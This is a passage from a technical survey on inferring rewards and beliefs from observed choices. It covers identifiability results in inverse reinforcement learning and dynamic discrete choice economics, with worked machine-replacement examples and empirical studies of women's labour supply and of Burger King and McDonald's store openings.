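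The median loss was zero in every class, so the mistake did not matter in a typical trial. The mean loss was between −0.04 and 0.23 in four of the classes, but 2.06 in the fifth, with a maximum of 24.7. In the fifth class, the person's set lacks the best path, and the person's and robot's sets each contain paths that the other does not, so the person's choice can be the worst path in the robot's set. In one such case, the person chose the better of two poor routes, and the robot inferred that the person wanted to maximise both the distance walked and the amount of lava crossed.

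Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would pick the same path from either set and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse. Every harmful mistake is then offset by an equally likely one that helps by the same amount. They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that people have more options than they do, because this makes the worst class less likely.

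These trials used random mismatches for convenience, but people's blind spots are unlikely to be random or symmetric. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person with a more realistic bias, who considered only paths that end at the goal and so overlooked a path that avoided the lava altogether. The robot became less certain of the reward than it should have been and lost 0.67, nearly three times the mean loss in any of the four milder classes.

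## Why choices alone cannot separate wants, beliefs and mistakes

A wrong behavioural model does more harm because observed choices usually don't show that it is wrong. Three different combinations of patience, belief and reward fitted the machine owner's choices exactly, and every model of this kind allows different combinations to fit the same choices.

### More unknowns than data

With |S| states and |A| actions, unlimited data on choices give |S|(|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The model has |S|²|A| + 1 unknowns: |S||A| rewards, |S||A|(|S| − 1) believed transition probabilities and a discount factor. For Zurcher's buses, that means 90 choice probabilities and 16,201 unknowns. An anchor action removes only 90 of the unknowns, while rational expectations removes 16,020.

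Counting does not settle the matter by itself, since a model can have too many parameters and still determine the ones that matter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact result for the softmax model. Take any choice probabilities that give every action some chance, and any function v of the state. Then exactly one reward produces those choices and also makes v the agent's value function, namely equation (6) with v in place of V:

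(10) r(s,a) = v(s) + σ log π(a|s) − β Σₛ' b(s'|s,a) v(s').

Cao and colleagues assume that the agent knows the true transition probabilities, but their proof also works for any other probabilities. An analyst can therefore pick any discount factor below one, any beliefs and any value for each state, and equation (10) will give a reward that fits the choices perfectly. In Zurcher's case, the analyst can freely choose 1 + 16,020 + 90 = 16,111 numbers, which is the number of unknowns minus the 90 numbers that the data provide.

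### The classical results in economics

Rust showed in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (1994) that, without further restrictions, choices do not determine the components of a DDC model, including its discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that the analyst must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden shocks, and the current reward and future value of one reference action. Only one set of rewards for the other actions then fits the data, but fixing these quantities differently gives a different set that fits equally well.

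This list is already long, and it omits beliefs because Magnac and Thesmar assume that agents know the true transition probabilities. They call this "quite a strong assumption". Because time is a state variable in their model, agents must even know economy-wide shocks in advance.

Magnac and Thesmar also point out that it is hard to explain how anyone could come to hold correct beliefs. A person who follows a fixed rule never sees what would happen after actions the rule excludes. Following Charles Manski, they note that such a person could still learn from others in the same observable situation who chose differently because their private shocks differed. This works only if the shocks carry no information about what happens next, the condition that Rust rejected for the newer buses.

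Manski also proved that any dynamic model of this kind has a static equivalent, in which β = 0 and the agent ignores the future. The machine owner who continues 90 per cent of the time could get a reward of 2.197 from continuing. In that case the owner's beliefs about breakdowns would not affect the choice.

More generally, he argues that many pairs of preferences and expectations lead to the same choices. A school leaver who turns down a university place may dislike studying, or may expect a degree to add little to later earnings. In the softmax model, an analyst can replace the beliefs b with any other beliefs b̃ and add β Σₛ' [b(s'|s,a) − b̃(s'|s,a)] V(s') to the reward without changing any Q(s,a) or choice probability. The error in equation (7) is the special case in which b̃ equals the true transition probabilities.

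### Allowing for any kind of mistake

All of these agents optimise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption as well. They imagine an observer who knows the environment and what a person would do in every state, so the observer has nothing more to learn from watching. The observer wants to split the person's policy π into a reward r and a planner g, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A split is compatible with the behaviour if g(r) = π.

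Any reward whatever belongs to some compatible split, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Consider again the manager who replaces every engine at 200,000 miles. Among the explanations that fit are these:

- The manager wants low costs and plans perfectly.
- The manager wants high costs and plans as badly as possible. Formally, the reward is −r and the planner is −g, where −g is defined by −g(r) = g(−r). Since −g(−r) = g(r), the behaviour is identical.
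- The manager never looks ahead, and likes replacing engines that have reached 200,000 miles and keeping those that have not. The reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The manager wants nothing and acts from habit.

Another possible explanation, and the one an outsider would find most natural, is that the manager wants low costs but has misjudged the risk of breakdowns.

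Two of the odd explanations have counterparts in the standard model. The short-sighted manager is a version of Manski's static agent. The manager who wants high costs corresponds to a negative σ. Changing the signs of both r and σ in equations (1) to (3) changes the signs of Q and V but leaves every choice probability unchanged. Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong σ is harmless therefore holds only if that σ is positive. Economists who take σ to be positive are assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer, which is plausible but cannot be established from choice data.

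An observer also cannot guard against this uncertainty by finding a policy that does tolerably well under every compatible reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy has some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply that theorem to this problem.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

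When many hypotheses fit the data, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument then has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward can obtain the policy by running one on the other. So K(π) ≤ K(g,r) + c, where c is a small constant, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
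2. A short program turns the policy into the short-sighted pair. It only has to assign a reward of 1 to the action that π prescribes and then pick the action with the highest immediate reward. The habit pair is just as easy to construct. Both are therefore close to the minimum complexity.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program. Whatever the intended pair is, its opposite is about equally simple.
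4. The intended pair is probably a good deal more complex than the policy, because it must also record which choices were mistakes and how bad they were.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as negation, are short. They leave the fourth as a conjecture and support it with examples from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The intended pair could separate this bias from people's real valuations only if it contained the bias's exact size and an account of why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found that subjects differed over which choices between gambles were rational in the Allais paradox, and that some changed their minds after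 hearing an argument. Any way of dividing behaviour into wants and errors therefore contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

To remedy this, Armstrong and Mindermann propose making a "normative assumption", an assumption about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. It may concern which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions.

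### Which premises carry the argument

One could invent a programming language in which the program for the intended pair is a single zero, but that language would have the answer built into it. The constant c deserves more attention than the choice of language, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of ten bits amounts to odds of about 1,000 to 1. But nothing ensures that such a difference would favour the intended pair. For example, a program that searches for the best plan is about as long as one that searches for the worst.

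A preference for simplicity cannot single out the intended pair, whether or not the conjecture in step 4 is true. It favours the wrong explanations if the conjecture is true, and even if the conjecture is false, the intended pair can at best tie with them, because of step 1. Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the habit pair, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the habit pair and the short-sighted pair, but a combination that uses one of them in some states and the other in the rest can still meet the requirement.

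The argument depends far more on placing no restrictions on the planner. If the analyst considers only agents who optimise given their beliefs, true or false, this excludes the manager who plans as badly as possible. Assuming a known positive discount factor also excludes the short-sighted manager. All of Manski's pairs of preferences and expectations remain. Restricting the class of errors therefore removes the most absurd explanations but leaves the ones economists argue about.

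Assuming that people are roughly competent rules out only some explanations of their choices. If the manager does reasonably well by his own standards, he cannot want high costs, because he would then be failing completely. But he could still like whatever he does, which would make his choices flawless. An assumption of near-rationality therefore has to come with some restriction on the reward, for example that it depends only on money spent. Knowing that Zurcher preferred lower costs would fix the sign of the reward, but not how much of his caution came from a fear of breakdowns.

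Assuming that a manager dislikes costs is a normative assumption, though an economist might disagree. A company's accounts can show what an engine costs, but evidence that the manager minds the expense comes from other things he has said or done, and interpreting those takes the same type of assumption. So Armstrong and Mindermann are right that some assumption must come from outside the choices, though it need not be elaborate or controversial. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah et al., 2019) tried to learn the planner from data, and even it needed assumptions to get started.

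An analyst can also reject the other premise, that behaviour is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the stronger one. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but they would first have to know which parts of her brain represented each.

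### Watching the agent in two environments

If the agent optimises and the analyst knows its beliefs, the remaining ambiguity is the function v in equation (10), and a second environment can remove it. Suppose the same reward governs behaviour under two transition laws, p₁ and p₂, and the agent knows both. Equation (10) then gives two expressions for r(s,a), and setting them equal gives

(11) σ log[π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)] = v₂(s) − v₁(s) + β Σₛ' [p₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') − p₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')].

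These are |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two laws differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which choices cannot identify. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses reward shaping to describe when this method fails. It fails if the analyst can shape the reward with one function in the first environment and another in the second, and get the same new reward in both.

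Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an easily checked condition: the matrix of coefficients in equation (11) must have rank 2|S| − 1. The matrix had this rank in all 100 of their randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions. On a grid of 100 squares, changing the probability of a random move from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to meet the condition. The condition can also hold for two agents in the same environment if their discount factors differ.

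The condition always fails if the agent cannot affect part of the state, such as the weather. An agent who gets a bonus on every rainy day behaves exactly like one who doesn't, so no number of environments will reveal the bonus. Rolland and colleagues found this in a model of a firm whose productivity varies independently of its investment, where the matrix had rank 552 but identification required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, two environments determined all three weights exactly. Even without that assumption, the two environments were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third, where productivity was far more volatile.

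This approach fails if the agent doesn't know the transition laws. Suppose the law changes from p₁ to p₂ and the agent doesn't notice. Its choices stay the same, so the left side of equation (11) is zero in every state. If the rank condition holds, v₁ and v₂ must then be constant, and equation (10) gives a reward of σ log π(a|s) plus a constant. The analyst has met every mathematical condition of the theorem, but the unique answer implies that the agent ignores the future and prefers the actions it chooses most often.

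Rolland and colleagues suggest that the data could come from a single agent in a changing environment, if the agent adapts to the changes. They also show how much error in the estimated transition probabilities the rank condition can tolerate. That result allows for the analyst's mistakes but still assumes that the agent plans with the true probabilities. Treating the agent's beliefs as unknown would increase the number of unknowns relative to choice probabilities, since each new environment would add far more beliefs than choice probabilities. The method can work with a mistaken agent if the analyst knows what the agent believes in each environment and uses those beliefs in equation (11).

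### Information that can break the tie

Some restrictions link the reward across states. Magnac and Thesmar showed that an analyst can find the discount factor by assuming that two states have the same "current value". The current value is the gain from taking some action now and the reference action next period, compared with taking the reference action both times. Abbring and Daljord, in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018), object that this comparison rarely matches the choices that economists study. They restrict the reward itself instead.

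In the machine example, suppose two models have the same reward for continuing but monthly breakdown risks of 0.1 and 0.4, and a broken machine of either model is worth 0.693. If owners know the risks, they continue 90 per cent of the time with the safer model and 79 per cent with the riskier one. The value of continuing is then 2.197 for the safer model and 1.308 for the riskier one, a difference of 0.889. The expected value of next month's machine differs by 2.142 − 1.205 = 0.937. Since the immediate rewards are equal, the whole difference in the value of continuing comes from the future, so the discount factor must be 0.889/0.937, or 0.95.

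Now suppose that owners of the riskier model also believe that their risk is 0.1. Both groups then continue 90 per cent of the time, so the same calculation gives a discount factor of zero. An analyst who assumes rational expectations would conclude that the owners don't care about the future, when they are patient but misinformed. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) uses restrictions on the shape of the reward function to find the discount factor.

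Restrictions over time can also help identify rewards. Cao and colleagues consider an agent with a deadline, a known final reward and a reward function that stays the same until then. The future matters less as the deadline approaches, so changes in the agent's behaviour help to separate immediate rewards from future ones. If the discount factor is known, this behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant under two conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and the time it spends in each state must vary enough across its possible sequences of actions. The calculation uses the true transition probabilities, so an agent who misjudges them would mislead the analyst here too.

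An analyst who knows the reward can learn something about beliefs from choices. In their tennis study, Anderson and colleagues give a server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so they can infer what servers believe about their chances. Rawat and Rust note that this inference also required restrictions on the form of the beliefs. An analyst can also survey people about their expectations and, if the answers seem trustworthy, use them in place of b in equation (6).

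Finally, the analyst can specify the form of the agent's error. A known error can even make choices more informative than rational ones. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues describe a rational person who moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the person's path does not show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but this helps only an analyst who knows that the person is optimistic. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues also found that a wrong model of a person's irrationality can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors can shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

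## Recovering mistaken beliefs from observed choices

An agent's beliefs, as well as its rewards, can be inferred from its choices if something changes its behaviour without changing either of them. A deadline does this, and Cao and colleagues used one to identify the rewards of an agent who knows the true transition probabilities. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, proved that the agent's beliefs can also be identified from how its choices change as the deadline approaches, without surveying its expectations.

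### A machine with a deadline

Suppose that the machine owner from the earlier example must close for good after a final month. The owner still gets 0.163 from continuing with a running machine and −0.658 with a broken one, has a discount factor of 0.95, believes that the risk of a breakdown is 0.1, and knows that a broken machine stays broken. Working backwards from the final month gives these probabilities of continuing:

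| Machine | Two months before the last | One month before the last | Last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 77.9% | 70.4% | 54.1% |
| Broken | 47.1% | 43.5% | 34.1% |

The owner continues less often as the end nears, because there is less future to stay for.

An analyst who has only this table and the discount factor can work out what the owner believes. By equation (5), minus the logarithm of the exit rate gives the value of each machine in each month. A running machine is worth 1.218 one month before the last and 0.778 in the last month, while a broken one is worth 0.571 and then 0.417. The log-odds of continuing with a running machine equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of next month's machine. They fall from 1.259 to 0.868 between the first two months of the table. The reward is the same in both months, so it cancels, and the whole fall of 0.391 comes from the future:

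0.391 = 0.95 × [(1 − q) × (1.218 − 0.778) + q × (0.571 − 0.417)].

The only unknown is q, the believed risk. The analyst can solve for it, getting 0.1, without knowing how often machines actually break down.

### Removing the reward by differencing over time

In most problems no action ends everything, so the analyst has to find the values V along with the beliefs. An and colleagues do this for any finite number of states J, given the discount factor and the distribution of the hidden shocks. Take σ = 1 and a reference action a₀. In period t, equations (1) and (3) give

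(12) log[πₜ(a|s)/πₜ(a₀|s)] = r(s,a) − r(s,a₀) + β Σₛ' [b(s'|s,a) − b(s'|s,a₀)] Vₜ₊₁(s').

Rewards and beliefs have no time subscript, because neither changes. Writing Δ for the change since the previous period, and subtracting the same equation for period t − 1, gives

(13) Δ log[πₜ(a|s)/πₜ(a₀|s)] = β Σₛ' [b(s'|s,a) − b(s'|s,a₀)] ΔVₜ₊₁(s').

The reward has gone, but the unknown values remain. They follow a rule of their own, since V equals the value of the reference action minus the logarithm of its probability:

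(14) ΔVₜ(s) = −Δ log πₜ(a₀|s) + β Σₛ' b(s'|s,a₀) ΔVₜ₊₁(s').

The last step combines the two equations to eliminate V. Beliefs sum to one, so only values relative to one state, say state J, matter. Define four objects, each covering the other J − 1 states:

- yₜ is the column of numbers on the left of equation (13).
- ℓₜ is the column of Δ log πₜ(a₀|s) − Δ log πₜ(a₀|J).
- M is the matrix of b(s'|s,a) − b(s'|s,a₀), the difference that the agent thinks its action makes.
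- N is the matrix of b(s'|s,a₀) − b(s'|J,a₀), the difference that the agent thinks its current state makes.

If M has an inverse, solving (13) for the change in values and substituting into (14) gives

(15) N M⁻¹ yₜ − β⁻¹ M⁻¹ yₜ₋₁ = ℓₜ.

The columns y and ℓ come from observed choices, while M and N contain only beliefs.

Each period supplies J − 1 such equations, and the matrices N M⁻¹ and M⁻¹ together contain 2(J − 1)² unknown numbers, so the analyst needs equation (15) for 2J − 2 different periods. Because the equation for each period uses choices from three consecutive periods, this takes 2J consecutive periods of data. A problem with three states requires six periods. Harold Zurcher faced no deadline, but even with one, his 90 mileage cells would require 180 months of data.

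The method also has two rank conditions. First, M must be invertible, so the agent must believe that the two actions lead to different futures and that the differences vary enough across states. Second, the square matrix whose columns stack yₜ on yₜ₋₁ must be invertible, so behaviour must change over time in enough different ways. An analyst can check the second condition directly from the data. It fails if the agent chooses the same way in every period, as someone who ignores the future would.

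Even then, the equations determine only differences between beliefs. Suppose an agent overestimates its chance of reaching a good state by the same amount in every state and for every action. This raises the value of every action equally, so the agent makes the same choices as it would without the bias. To recover the beliefs themselves, An and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the agent's beliefs for one action in one state. They suggest using an extreme state in which the agent might plausibly be correct, and cite a survey in which people's beliefs about their own survival matched the actuarial tables at age 68.

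A wrong guess about this one belief shifts all the other estimated beliefs by the same amount, but it leaves M, N and the rewards relative to a₀ unchanged. To get the rewards themselves, the analyst still has to assume the reward for a₀ in every state, as in the standard model.

If the analyst knows the agent's beliefs about every outcome of one action, J + 1 periods of data are enough, or the analyst can use the full 2J periods to find the discount factor too. Observing the agent's final period also reduces the data needed. The agent then has no future to form beliefs about, so the analyst can calculate the reward differences directly from its choices. In the machine example, the last month's log-odds are log(0.541/0.459) = 0.163, which is the reward. When the data include the final period, 2J − 2 periods are enough, or J − 1 if the analyst also knows the beliefs about one action.

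An and colleagues extend the result to a population with a known number of types that differ in beliefs, rewards or both. They use each person's earlier and later choices as separate evidence of that person's type to recover each type's choice probabilities. They then apply the same equations to each type.

### Problems that never end

An agent with no deadline has the same choice probabilities in every period, so differencing over time leaves nothing to work with. An and colleagues replace time with an additional state variable w that meets three conditions:

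- The agent knows how w moves, even if it is wrong about everything else.
- The movements of w and of the main state s are independent, given the action and their current values.
- The reward is a straight line in w, r(s,w,a) = r₁(s,a) + r₂(s,a)w.

For the machine owner, w might be the price of fuel. The owner may misjudge breakdowns but follow the fuel market closely, and each one-penny increase in the price adds the same amount to the monthly bill.

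The analyst must also know the agent's beliefs about one action, a₀, and set its reward to zero in every state. These assumptions are enough to compute V from the choice probabilities. Let V̄ₐ(s',w) be the average of V(s',w') over next period's w' after action a. Then

(16) log[π(a|s,w)/π(a₀|s,w)] = r₁(s,a) + r₂(s,a)w + β Σₛ' b(s'|s,a) V̄ₐ(s',w) − β Σₛ' b(s'|s,a₀) V̄ₐ₀(s',w).

Taking second differences in w, meaning the change in the change between neighbouring values, removes the reward because the reward is linear in w. The remaining expression is linear in the J unknown beliefs b(s'|s,a). The analyst needs J second differences to solve for them, so w must take at least J + 2 values.

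In effect, the method identifies beliefs from the curvature in the agent's response to w. The current fuel bill is assumed to be linear in the fuel price, so any curvature in the owner's log-odds of continuing as the price rises must come from what the owner expects in the future. This inference depends heavily on the linearity assumption. If the owner runs the machine for fewer hours when fuel is expensive, the fuel bill is nonlinear, and the analyst would attribute its curvature to a belief about breakdowns. Rust's test of whether Zurcher looked ahead had the same weakness, since its result depended on the assumed shape of the cost curve.

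### Performance in simulations

An and colleagues estimate rewards and beliefs together by maximum likelihood. They don't recommend solving equation (15) directly, because inverting a nearly singular matrix makes the answer unstable. They tested the maximum likelihood method on simulated agents with two actions and three states, running 1,000 replications with samples of 300 to 2,500 agents.

Wrongly imposing rational expectations caused large errors in the estimated rewards. The true rewards were −2, 0.4 and 2.1, but assuming correct beliefs gave estimates of about −2.53, 0.24 and 2.56, errors of 27, 40 and 22 per cent. These errors were almost the same with 300 agents as with 2,500. Estimating the beliefs as well gave −2.00, 0.40 and 2.13 in the largest sample. When the simulated agents did hold correct beliefs, the flexible estimator still found the right rewards but was less precise.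 With 300 agents, the standard deviation of the third reward estimate rose from 0.25 to 0.36.

The belief estimates were much worse. With 2,500 agents and one known belief, estimates of a true belief of 0.6 averaged 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.31, and estimates of a true belief of 0.2 averaged 0.38. In the simulations without a deadline, one estimated belief had a standard deviation of 0.43, where the maximum for a number between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Imposing rational expectations in those simulations shifted the rewards by only 5 to 15 per cent. The method therefore looks more useful for protecting reward estimates than for measuring beliefs.

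### Women's work and household income

An and colleagues applied the finite-horizon method to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), a long-running survey of American families. Their sample has 23,225 yearly observations of 1,767 women aged 39 to 60, each observed for at least six years. In the model, a household decides each year whether the wife works, and the last decision comes at age 60. The state is household income, which is low (up to $17,000), medium (up to $150,000) or high. The discount factor is 0.95. The researchers treated one belief as known by assuming that high-income households with a working wife know their true prospects.

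The estimated beliefs differ enormously from what happened to these households. The three figures in each cell are the chances, in per cent, of low, medium and high income next year:

| Income now | Wife works | Believed | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 39.4 / 35.5 / 25.2 | 74.7 / 25.0 / 0.2 |
| Low | Yes | 56.5 / 28.3 / 15.2 | 75.2 / 24.7 / 0.2 |
| Medium | No | 24.3 / 55.6 / 20.1 | 6.9 / 92.1 / 1.1 |
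| Medium | Yes | 33.0 / 43.2 / 23.8 | 3.9 / 94.7 / 1.4 |
| High | No | 45.0 / 30.5 / 24.5 | 0.7 / 23.7 / 75.6 |
| High | Yes | Correct by assumption | 0.2 / 29.7 / 70.1 |

An and colleagues conclude that poor households are too optimistic and rich ones too pessimistic. They then use the estimated rewards to predict how women would behave with correct beliefs. At age 55, the probability of working would rise from 45.9 to 47.5 per cent for women in low-income households and from 63.0 to 64.6 per cent for those in medium-income households. In high-income households it would fall from 65.0 to 61.2 per cent.

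The table explains the directions. The estimates suggest that low-income households think they are more likely to stay poor if the wife works (56.5 per cent against 39.4), when in fact it makes almost no difference, so correcting the mistake removes a reason for her not to work. They also suggest that high-income households think they will probably lose their income if she stops, when in fact they are slightly more likely to keep it. Correcting that belief removes a reason for her to keep working.

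These beliefs are hard to accept literally, though. A family living on less than $17,000 would have to believe it had a one-in-four chance of making more than $150,000 next year if the wife stays at home. This implausibility comes partly from the assumption about the known belief, since moving 15 percentage points from high to medium income in every believed row, including the last, would fit the choices exactly as well. The researchers also had little evidence about the top group, which makes up less than 5 per cent of the observations.

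The larger problem is that choices in this model barely depend on beliefs. In the fitted model, concern for the future changes the log-odds of working at age 55 by between 0.04 and 0.17, depending on income, and ten unknown belief probabilities have to be estimated from shifts like these. The probability that a low-income woman works changes by less than a hundredth of a percentage point between ages 55 and 56, and by more than one point only in the final year. Yet the reported standard errors of the beliefs, 0.02 to 0.12, are mostly much smaller than the spread in the simulations with 2,500 agents. The women have longer histories than the simulated agents, but most of the extra years are far from the deadline, where the fitted probabilities barely change with age.

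### What would break the method

Equation (15) treats every change in behaviour as an effect of the approaching end, as Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) point out in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*. Anything else that changes behaviour over time therefore ends up in the estimated beliefs. The machine with a deadline shows how serious this can be. Suppose the analyst uses the same calculation as before, but one of the assumptions is false:

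| What is really happening | Risk that the analyst infers |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold and the owner believes the risk is 10% | 10% |
| The owner learns, and lowers the believed risk from 20% to 10% after the first of the three months | 39% |
| Continuing with a running machine pays 0.05 more in the next-to-last month only | 26% |
| The owner's discount factor is 0.90, not 0.95 | 18% |
| The owner decides by tossing a coin 5% of the time | 12% |

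Learning causes the worst error here. The owner never believed that the risk was above 20 per cent, and the analyst's estimate moves in the wrong direction. An and colleagues assume that people do not learn, and leave learning for future work. They argue that a fixed belief matches empirical work in which people report their expectations only once, but surveying people once does not show that their beliefs stay fixed. A household whose income stayed the same year after year would have many chances to revise a belief as wrong as those in the table.

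The assumption is also least plausible where beliefs are most likely to be wrong. Aguirregabiria (2019) describes a study by Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes of the British electricity market after deregulation. Power companies' bids varied widely in the first year and then settled down over the next two, although demand and costs were steady. The companies were presumably learning about each other, and a method that holds beliefs fixed could not describe that learning.

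Changes in the reward are nearly as harmful. The 0.05 in the table is about 4 per cent of the standard deviation of the hidden shocks. The PSID study assumes that working is equally attractive at 40 and at 60, apart from its effect on future income. Worsening health or a husband's retirement would violate this assumption, and the effect on choices would be mistaken for a belief about income.

The error from imperfect optimisation depends on the form it takes. The coin-tossing owner causes only a small error, because random choices add about the same noise in every month. Someone who discounts the future more heavily than the analyst assumes, or who notices the deadline only when it is close, responds to the deadline at a different time, and the method infers beliefs from that timing. An analyst with more periods of data than the method needs can at least check whether they all imply the same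 beliefs. In the learning example, the last two months alone imply a risk of 10 per cent, while all three imply 39 per cent, so at least one assumption is false, although this check cannot identify which.

### Beliefs about competitors

Firms have to predict their competitors' actions as well as their customers'. Industrial economists usually assume equilibrium beliefs, meaning that each firm knows the true probabilities of its rivals' actions. This is rational expectations applied to other players. To test this assumption, an economist needs an exclusion restriction, in this case a variable that affects the rival but does not directly affect the firm's own profit.

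Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, explains the idea with two firms that each choose a high or a low price. Let z be the rival's wage costs. Let b(z) be the probability that the firm assigns to the rival charging the high price. The firm gains r₀ from charging the high price instead of the low one if the rival's price is low, and r₁ if the rival's price is high. With logit shocks, the firm's log-odds of choosing the high price are

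(17) L(z) = r₀ + b(z)(r₁ − r₀).

For each z the data give one number, L(z), which is not enough to find three unknowns. But the rival's wages affect only b. If they change and the firm's pricing changes too, the firm must have changed its mind about what the rival will do. Comparing three wage levels eliminates both r₀ and r₁:

(18) [b(z₁) − b(z₂)] / [b(z₁) − b(z₃)] = [L(z₁) − L(z₂)] / [L(z₁) − L(z₃)].

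The economist can compute the right-hand side from the firm's choices. If the firm holds equilibrium beliefs, the left-hand side must equal the same ratio computed from the rival's actual behaviour. Suppose the rival charges the high price 20, 40 and 80 per cent of the time at the three wage levels, so that its ratio is (40 − 20)/(80 − 20), or one third. If the firm's log-odds at those wage levels are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the right-hand side is one half, so the firm does not hold equilibrium beliefs.

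Aguirregabiria shows that a variable that changes the slope of demand does not identify beliefs, because it changes the firm's revenue and its expectations about the rival at the same time. Economists often use such variables to detect collusion.

The test can also miss mistaken beliefs. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is half as responsive as it really is, so that b(z) = 0.25 + p(z)/2, where p(z) is the true probability. The ratio in equation (18) is then the same as for correct beliefs, and the firm passes. An economist who therefore used p(z) in equation (17) would estimate r₁ − r₀, the effect of the rival's price on the firm's profit, at half its true size.

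Knowing the firm's beliefs at two values of z solves this problem. The economist can then calculate r₁ − r₀ from the change in log-odds between those two values, find r₀, and use equation (17) to recover b(z) at every other value of z. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, prove corresponding results for dynamic games, in which today's decisions affect future profits. The exclusion restriction alone allows a likelihood ratio test of whether beliefs are in equilibrium. With reliable estimates of beliefs at two values of the excluded variable, it also identifies the remaining beliefs and useful functions of the payoffs.

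This method lets beliefs and payoffs change freely over time, unlike the method based on deadlines, so it allows for learning. It can do so because it compares firms facing different rivals in many local markets, rather than the same agent at different dates.

### Burger King and McDonald's

Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied their method to store openings by McDonald's and Burger King in the early years of fast food in the United Kingdom. Aguirregabiria reports that, in simple regressions, Burger King was much less likely to open a store where it already had several, but the number of McDonald's stores made almost no difference. McDonald's did respond to the number of Burger King stores. Standard models of entry by firms with competing products cannot produce this pattern.

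The excluded variable is the competitor's network of stores in the previous year. A firm's own past network affects its profits because it has already paid to open those stores and because running stores near each other is cheaper. By assumption, the competitor's past network matters to the firm only because it helps predict what the competitor will do next. Aguirregabiria and Magesan obtain the known beliefs by assuming that each firm predicts its competitor correctly in markets close to the competitor's existing stores. They place no restriction on beliefs about markets further away, where the competitor has not yet opened stores.

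They found significant evidence of biased beliefs, which Aguirregabiria and colleagues attribute to Burger King. Imposing correct beliefs made the estimated effect of competition on profits substantially too small, for the same reason as in the example of the half-responsive rival. An economist who assumes that Burger King knew what McDonald's would do must explain its indifference as a lack of concern about competition, while one who allows for mistakes can conclude that competition hurt Burger King but that the firm failed to anticipate it.

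This result depends on both assumptions. If customers form habits, last year's McDonald's stores might reduce Burger King's profits directly, and the exclusion restriction would fail. If Burger King also misjudged nearby markets, the estimates of its mistakes elsewhere would be wrong too.

Firms may also fail a test of equilibrium beliefs because they optimise poorly, even if their beliefs are correct. Hortaçsu and Puller studied bidding in the Texas electricity market, where they had data on each firm's costs. Large firms bid roughly as they should have to maximise profit, while small firms bid so steeply that they sold little power even when selling more would have been profitable. Hortaçsu and Puller interviewed traders and attributed this to the limited strategic ability of small firms' bidding departments. Better information about rivals might not help a department that cannot calculate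 a good bid. Aguirregabiria notes that the small firms' mistakes caused a larger efficiency loss than the large firms' market power did.

### Internal models in inverse reinforcement learning

IRL researchers have also estimated transition probabilities and rewards together, though often for a different reason. When no simulator is available, they usually work in two stages, as Rust did, estimating the transition probabilities from recorded demonstrations before inferring the reward. But experts avoid bad actions, so the recordings contain little data on where those actions lead.

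Herman and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, use the expert's choices to fill this gap. If the expert chooses actions based on their consequences, then avoiding an action is evidence about what it would lead to. Combining this evidence with the recorded transitions improved their estimates of both the reward and the dynamics in simulations. The approach relies more heavily on rational expectations than the two-stage method does, because choices are evidence about the environment only if the expert understands it. An expert who overestimates the danger of an action would distort the estimates of both the dynamics and the reward.

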